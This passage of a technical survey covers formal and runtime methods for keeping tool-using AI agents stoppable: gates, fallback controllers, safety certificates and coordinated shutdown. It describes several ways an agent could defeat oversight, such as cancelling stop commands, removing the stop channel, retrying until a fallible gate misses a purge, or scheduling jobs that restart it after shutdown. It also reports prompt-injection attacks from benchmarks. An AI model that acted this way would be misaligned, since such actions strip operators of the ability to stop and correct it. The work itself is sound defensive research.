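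The other example is a manufacturing cell that makes two types of product. A user chooses the type with a switch, and after the switch is changed, the cell may deliver at most one more product of the previous type. The standard method produces a supervisor that lets the machine make either type at any time. If the robot is holding the wrong type, the supervisor delays delivery until the user changes the switch again. This satisfies the nonblocking requirement but overrides the user's choice.

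Ware and Malik propose dividing events into progressive and non-progressive ones. Only progressive events may appear on the paths that show a task can still be completed. Non-progressive events can still happen, and the supervisor has to handle them, but completing the task must not depend on them. In the formula above, ⟨P⟩ replaces ⟨A⟩, where P is the set of progressive events, and [U] stays the same. When resets are non-progressive, the board-game supervisor has to keep a good ending reachable within the current game. In the manufacturing cell, treating changes of the switch as non-progressive yields a supervisor that prevents the machine from producing another workpiece while one is still on its way out. Checking the requirement takes no extra work, because the backward search skips non-progressive events.

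On the server, declaring power failures non-progressive makes the gate block purge again. If restore is also non-progressive, s2 no longer counts as recoverable, and the gate blocks remove.

That last result agrees with the operator reading, but the two approaches can differ. Suppose that stopping takes two commands, "prepare" and "confirm", and that the agent can cancel the first before the operator sends the second. From every state that the gate allows, a path made up entirely of the operator's steps still leads to off, so the requirement with progressive events holds. However, the operator cannot force the stop, because the agent may cancel every time. The requirement rules out paths that depend on help nobody should count on, but it still accepts paths that the agent can block.

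### Keeping a stopping plan ready

Nobody can compute the whole recoverable set for a car in traffic or a server with millions of files. Runtime assurance instead pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted gate and a simple, trusted fallback controller, and requires only that the fallback can take over from the system's current state.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the classic design. A complex controller runs the plant in normal operation. Engineers verify a simpler controller and work out in advance a region of states from which it can keep the plant safe. If the complex controller is about to take the plant out of that region, a switch hands control to the simpler one.

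A shield checks each action that a machine-learned controller proposes against a model, and blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. Ray notes that this assumes a finite model and a rule that the shield can check without error. Probabilistic shields extend the idea to systems with random behaviour.

Other designs check a plan for the present situation while the system runs:

- Model predictive shielding simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback controller. The action goes ahead only if the simulation ends in a state where the system can safely remain.
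- Gatekeeper, a design for robots, looks for a trajectory that follows the untrusted controller for a while and then switches to the fallback. Until it finds a new one that passes the check, the robot keeps to the last one that did.
- Pek and co-authors use fail-safe trajectories for self-driving cars. A car follows its intended trajectory only if its software has also found a way to branch off and come to a safe stop, whatever the other road users may legally do.

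With these designs, the gate on the server can allow more actions. Suppose a trusted fallback program can restore the channel and then stop the server, and the gate blocks all the agent's actions while the program runs. The plan "restore, stop" then works in s2 without the agent's cooperation, so the gate can allow remove even under the operator reading and has to block only purge. But if the disk may fail in s2, the plan is not guaranteed to work, and the gate must block remove again.

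### Why a plan always exists

Call a plan valid in a state if the fallback, following it from there, reaches off within a known number of steps whatever uncontrollable events occur. The plan may contain choices that depend on what happens. The argument needs four assumptions:

- The gate holds a valid plan when the system starts.
- The model includes everything the system might do, and the fallback's actions work as the model describes.
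- The gate lets an action take effect only after finding a plan that is valid in every state the action could lead to. Waiting counts as an action, because faults can occur in the meantime.
- The gate finishes each check in time, and the agent cannot bypass the gate or alter the fallback or its stored plan.

We can prove by induction that the gate holds a valid plan after every step until the system is off. It holds one at the start by the first assumption. Suppose it holds a valid plan p in the current state. If it allows the next action, it has already found a plan that is valid in whatever state results, and it replaces p with that plan. If it finds no such plan, the fallback takes the first step of p. Since p leads to off whatever uncontrollable events occur, the rest of p is valid in the new state.

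The operator can therefore make the gate run its stored plan at any moment, and the system will reach the off state. If the gate and the fallback count as part of the operator's side, this is the operator reading of the requirement.

For example, the gate starts in s0 with the plan "stop". When the agent proposes edit, the gate allows it because "stop" also works in s1. The agent next proposes remove, and the gate finds the plan "restore, stop" for s2 before allowing the channel to be removed. The agent then proposes purge. No plan leads from s3 to off, so the gate blocks purge and keeps the plan "restore, stop". It can run that plan immediately or, if waiting in s2 is safe, let the agent propose another action.

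Each valid plan shows that one state belongs to the recoverable set. The gate needs only that, so the proof does not use the set itself. However, the gate will sometimes block a harmless action because it could not find a plan in time. The conservative lookahead supervisors of Chung and colleagues have the same tradeoff.

### What blocking costs

Ray measured the downside of blocking on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which language-model agents carry out tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. The agent used a model with 7 billion parameters and ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates, in which another language model judged every proposed call.

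| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do, and the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The other gate hardly reduced task completion, but its effect on attacks was too small to be statistically significant.

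Blocking also changed what the agent did next, so each gate prevented some attacks but created others. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22.

For this reason, a team cannot use records made without a gate to work out how many harmless actions the gate would block. Ray proves this with two agents that each make two proposals. The first proposal breaks the rules with probability q, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that tolerates no risk has to block it. Without a gate, both agents always make a harmless second proposal, so their records look identical. After a block, agent A still makes a harmless second proposal, but agent B's breaks the rules with probability p. The gate can let A's second proposal through but has to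 block B's. On average, it blocks 1 − q harmless actions by A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) by B. If p and q are both one half, the gate blocks twice as many harmless actions by B as by A.

A gate can block less if it uses more of an episode's history. In another two-step model, where an agent may retry after a block, Ray computed the lowest possible intervention cost when at most 5% of episodes may turn out unsafe. It was 0.551 for gates that use the whole history, 0.863 for gates that use only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for gates with a fixed threshold.

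Retries matter for safety too if the gate makes mistakes. Suppose the agent can purge the backup through many scripts and the gate misses 1% of them. If the agent tries 100 scripts and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one purge gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The induction argument does not cover this gate, because the gate sometimes lets actions through without a valid plan.

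Some of the lost performance comes from the requirement itself. On the operator reading, the gate never lets the agent remove the stop channel, even to replace it with a better one. If the operator has a second way to stop the server that the agent cannot affect, the operator can still reach Off from s2, so the gate can allow the replacement.

Checks also take time, and conditions can change before they finish. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres during a check that takes a tenth of a second, so the plan has to be valid where the car will be when the check ends. On a server, other actions may take effect in the meantime. Suppose there are two copies of the backup and the agent asks to delete both at once. If the gate checks the requests separately, each looks harmless because the other copy would remain, but together they would delete both copies. The gate therefore has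 to treat every action it has approved as if it had already happened. Besanson (2026) points out in *One Gate Is Not Enough* that when several gates check the same action and one of them alters it, the others have to check it again.

The gate and the fallback can also fail together. If both run on the agent's server, a full disk may disable both. If both rely on the same table and the restore command it lists no longer works, the gate approves a removal based on a plan that the fallback cannot carry out. More testing of either program against the table would not reveal this error.

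A watchdog that cuts the power gives some protection against such failures if it shares little with the gate. Suppose the gate and the watchdog each fail in one emergency out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency out of a million. But if 5% of each component's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bug in software that both use, they fail together about once in 20,000 emergencies, roughly fifty times as often. When most joint failures have a shared cause, making either component more reliable on its own helps little. The team gains more by giving the watchdog its own hardware and software, and an account that neither the agent nor the gate can use.

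## Applying these designs to AI agents that use tools

Nobody has a ready-made table of states and steps for an AI agent that calls tools. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safety guarantees for AI systems from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
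- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can stay a black box, because the guarantee concerns its effects. The proposal is a research agenda, and much of the work remains. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas (2026) reviewed publications from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task.

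Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows specifications in a probabilistic version of CTL, which can express intervention preservation as "with probability 1, the system stays in states from which it reaches off with positive probability". If the world model is a Markov chain, a transition system in which every step has a known probability, this requirement is equivalent to AG EF off.

Their requirements for the world model fit less well. The model must include every relevant future effect and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Including too much is right for checking that harm never happens, but checking AG EF off also needs must-steps, which are transitions the real system is guaranteed to have. Otherwise the check could rely on a path to off that exists only in the model.

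### What to prove beforehand and what to leave to runtime

The requirement has two parts, one for each operator. A team has to prove the EF part, that a path to the off state exists, before deployment because no single execution can show it. The team uses the model to compute the recoverable set and prove that the gate's rule keeps the system inside it. At runtime, the gate has to identify the current state, apply the rule to each proposed action and check that the observed steps still fit the model.

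Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system when observations contradict the world model and handing control to a trusted backup, as in runtime assurance. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. One remedy, which works like a very slow heartbeat, is to approve the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again.

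*Soteria* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. It checks an agent's plan against policies and tool descriptions before execution, and at runtime it blocks any call that would break a policy. On 207 tasks it had no violations, and its average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. However, its policies are formulas about the agent's execution trace, so they cannot express that the agent can still be stopped.

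### A bound for every agent behind the gate

Ali Baheri and Peng Wei (October 2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a gate whose guarantee does not depend on which agent it controls. Engineers first choose a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent may write files and whether it is in a protected folder. The values of these facts form the state, which replaces the whole transcript. The engineers also sort tool calls into a finite number of types. One type, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the episode.

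For each state and type of call, the engineers list every result the call could have. The probabilities of these results come from logs. Which calls an agent makes depends on what happened earlier, so the number of observations in a log is not independent of their results. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n observations of each call. With k possible results, R pairs of state and call, and a permitted error probability δ, they compute

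β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ))

The confidence set C(s, a) for call a in state s contains every probability distribution over the listed results whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most β. A single probability can therefore differ from its observed frequency by up to β/2. With n = 1,000, k = 2, R = 20 and δ = 0.05, β/2 is 5.8 percentage points. If the logs contain fewer than n observations, the set contains every distribution over the listed results, including one in which the worst result is certain.

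Let V_t(s) be the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within t calls. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. In all other states it starts at V₀(s) = 0, and then

V_t(s) = max over permitted a of max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · V_{t−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The outer maximum assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous permitted call, and the inner one that the environment behaves as badly as the logs allow. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the bound holds for all agents behind the gate at once, so a team can replace the language model without recomputing it. A program starts with everything permitted and forbids one call at a time until the bound is within a chosen budget.

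Baheri and Wei first tested this on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. With a budget of 10% and logs of 12,000 episodes, the bound was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. But the gate in the first test forbade about half of all moves.

In the second environment, an agent has to change a production file after getting confirmation. It does harm if, for example, it gains access to the production folder before confirmation and then deletes something there. The 4,000 logged episodes came from a scripted agent that never did this. When a gate treated the observed frequencies as if they were exact, it certified the risk as zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent always caused harm. Baheri and Wei's gate forbade 4.2% of the 96 pairs of state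 and call, and the adversary caused no harm. A gate that forbade every pair seen fewer than ten times was equally safe but forbade 80.2%.

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind this gate without adjusting it: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each model run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, about a quarter of which contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the gate, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With the gate, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which puts the average rate below 0.29% at 95% confidence.

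At the less random setting, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes when no gate was present. The gate blocked all 39 deletions the model attempted, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the gate. The 3-billion-parameter model completed 3.3% of its tasks without the gate and 38.7% with it, because after a block it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

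The gate blocked the dangerous calls even though the hazard never appeared in the logs, because the engineers' lists included a harmful result that the logs could not rule out. Baheri and Wei point out that the guarantee fails if a list omits a possible result. The chosen facts must also capture everything about the past that affects what a call does next. A statistical test on the logs found no sign of missing information in either environment, and it detected the gap when Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation. Such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but can't prove that it is adequate.

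### The assumption that HALT always works

Baheri and Wei assume that "stopping is always possible", meaning that HALT leads with certainty from any state that is not yet unsafe to a safe state that the system never leaves. This takes for granted the strong version of intervention preservation, in which the stop command is enabled in every state. The assumption is reasonable if the agent can affect the world only through the gate and nothing it started keeps running, because the gate can then stop forwarding calls. On the example server, a permitted remove call would make the assumption false, but the computed risk could still be zero because losing the stop channel does not count as harm.

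The same method can bound the risk of losing the ability to stop if the team counts the unrecoverable states as unsafe. On the operator reading, these are s2 and s3. Stop works in the other two running states, s0 and s1, so the table now justifies the assumption about HALT. However, the method requires that the system can never leave an unsafe state, and restore leads from s2 back to s0. The team must therefore add a fact, "the operator has lost control at some point", which stays true once it becomes true.

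On the cooperative reading, only s3 is unsafe. This reading needs no such fact, because once off is unreachable, it stays unreachable. But HALT does not work in s2, so the gate has to permit another action there, such as restore.

Suppose each work step in s2 has a small risk of a disk failure that leads to s3, and every other step has only one possible result. The logs contain 10 failures in 10,000 work steps in s2. With R = 20 and δ = 0.05 as before, the bound must allow for a failure rate of 1.9% instead of the observed 0.1%. The most dangerous agent edits, removes the channel and then works. The table gives the bound on the probability of losing the ability to stop within ten calls.

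| Calls forbidden | Cooperative reading | Operator reading |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| purge | 14.4% | 100% |
| purge and remove | 0% | 0% |

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the real risk in the 14.4% case is 0.8%. A million observations with the same failure rate would lower the bound to 2.2%.

A positive bound is weaker than AG EF off, which requires off to remain reachable throughout every possible execution. The confidence set leaves some probability for every listed result, so the bound is zero only if no sequence of permitted calls and listed results leads to an unrecoverable state. The proof then doesn't depend on the logs. On the cooperative reading, the server has five states, so a bound of zero for four calls holds for any number of calls. The gated server therefore satisfies AG EF off, provided the team computed the unrecoverable states with the gate's blocks in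 place.

### What has to be known about each call

For this calculation, the team has to know every result that each type of call might have in each state (the may-steps) and which results it can rely on as ways back (the must-steps). Baheri and Wei's lists provide only the may-steps. Adding a result to a list never invalidates their bound for a fixed set of unsafe states. But if the team searches the same lists for ways back, an added result can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable.

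Logs can provide some evidence about must-steps. If restore worked in 970 of 1,000 logged attempts, every success rate in the confidence set from the earlier example is at least 91%. If nobody ever tried it, the set includes a success rate of zero. The types of call also have to be specific enough to separate calls with different effects. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only backup may use the same tool, so the type or the state has to include the file's path.

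*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires the agent to attach to each call a proof that the contract will still hold after any result the tool's model allows. A small program checks the proof before the call runs. A contract for the server could require that there always be a valid plan for reaching the off state. The agent would then have to supply the plan, and the gate would only check it, which is usually easier than finding one. This would reduce how often the gate blocks a harmless action because it ran out of time to find a plan. It does not help if restore works in the tool's model but not in reality.

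### Policies that people write for agents

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks agents whose developers have laid out the work as a graph of steps, such as calling a model, using a tool or asking a human. It extracts the graph from agents built with any of four common frameworks and runs six checks on the graph's structure. It also translates policies into small automata, which it can run against every path in the graph before deployment or against events at runtime.

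Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies on topics such as payments, privacy and software deployment. All 15 can be expressed in their language, which has seven forms and covers only safety properties. Even a rule written as "after a deployment, approval eventually follows" is violated only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval complies. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they designed both the language and the policies, so the fact that all 15 fit is weak evidence about what other teams need. The policies in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are also safety properties of finite traces. On 152 recorded runs, the paper's monitor found 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

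None of these policies can express that stopping stays possible, but one of Agentproof's structural checks comes close. It tests whether every step reachable from the start can still lead to an exit, which is AG EF exit on the graph. Agentproof searches backward from the exits, the same way one computes the recoverable set. In a test set of 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults, this check found a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever with no path to an exit. Agentproof checks a graph of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second.

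However, an exit is the ordinary end of the work, and the agent may have to choose the branch that leads there, so this is the cooperative reading. The check also treats every branch in the graph as possible, which can cause false alarms about the policies but no missed violations. For exits, the check can miss a trap, because the only way out may be a branch that the model would never choose. The graph contains only the order of steps, so the check can't distinguish a tool that deletes the stop channel from any other tool.

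*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, predicts violations instead of checking a fixed graph. It describes the agent and its surroundings with a few true-or-false facts and learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. At each step, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for a simulated household agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini.

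| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

In simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. Increasing the threshold to 0.5 raised the false-alarm rate on safe runs to 75%.

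Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, but a formal guarantee for the household agent would have required between 530 and 100,000 runs. The learned chain also reflects how the agent tends to act, so a team that replaces the language model has to learn a new chain. Baheri and Wei avoid this dependence by assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices.

The experiments with ProbGuard did not test the ability to stop, and its stopping mode assumes that a stop works. A team could label s3 as unsafe and get a warning before a purge, but it should not use the learned chain to decide which states are unrecoverable. ProbGuard assigns at least a small positive probability to every step its rules allow, to avoid treating rare steps as impossible. Suppose the rules allow work and restore whenever the channel is missing, and the recorded runs contain 1,000 work steps and no restore.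 The chain gives restore a probability of 1 in 1,002, so off always looks reachable. With the raw frequencies, restore would look impossible even if nobody had tried it.

### What "off" has to include

In the example, "off" means the server has stopped for good. But an agent with tools can leave things behind that keep running after its server stops. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes agents that have delegated work to other agents, scheduled future actions, started separate programs or saved instructions that others will read later. Stopping the agent can even set off new activity, if a program is set to start a task when the agent's regular signal stops. A watchdog that cuts the power to the agent's server would trigger such a program on another machine.

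A small model shows what this does to the requirement. The agent may schedule a job that restarts it after a stop.

| State | Situation | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| j0 | agent running, no job | work → j0; schedule → j1; stop → off |
| j1 | agent running, restart job scheduled | work → j1; cancel → j0; stop → j2 |
| j2 | agent stopped, restart job waiting | cancel → off; restart → j1 |
| off | agent stopped, no job | none |

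The operator issues stop and cancel. From every state some path leads to off, so AG EF off holds. If the job instead runs on another company's machine and nobody can cancel it, off is unreachable once the job exists. Stop still works whenever the agent is running, but the job restarts the agent after each stop from j1. In a model that counted j2 as off, AG EF off would still appear to hold. Having stop enabled in every running state no longer guarantees AG EF off, because stop need not lead to off.

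Baheri and Wei's assumption about HALT has the same gap. An agent could use a permitted call to schedule a deletion for midnight, and the deletion would still happen even if the gate halted the agent at 11 p.m. The state therefore has to include pending work. Biyani and colleagues tested whether agents accept shutdown requests, but accepting every request doesn't help if an agent's jobs continue without it.

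Lu calls the remedy coordinated shutdown and describes it for AI systems under evaluation. The environment keeps a record, which the agents cannot alter, of all the work they start or delegate and the permissions it uses. To shut down, a controller proceeds as follows:

1. It uses the record to find all related work.
2. It disables any task that would start when the agent's signal disappears. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over.
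3. It stops the agents, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and saved instructions that could restart the work, and revokes access.
4. A separate verifier checks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions.

On the operator reading, the agent must also be unable to start new work while the controller cancels existing work. The gate should therefore block all new calls before the controller starts cancelling.

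*Sema Code* (2026), a framework for coding agents, gives an agent and its sub-agents one shared stop signal and does not let sub-agents start more sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends passing an interruption down to sub-agents, which may otherwise keep running unnoticed after someone terminates their supervisor. Neither measure reaches an agent that another organisation runs. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) notes that receiving updates about a remote task does not give control over the agent carrying it out.

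A gate can prevent such cases by treating "some work exists that the operator cannot cancel" as an unrecoverable state. It would then allow the agent to delegate or schedule a job only if there is a tested way to cancel it. The model does not have to track every job separately, which keeps the number of states small. But the gate needs a complete record of jobs, because an unrecorded job can restart an agent that the model represents as off.

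Lu points out that even a complete shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recall information already sent. A system can satisfy AG EF off and still cause such effects before anyone stops it, so if these effects are unacceptable, the gate needs a separate rule to prevent them.
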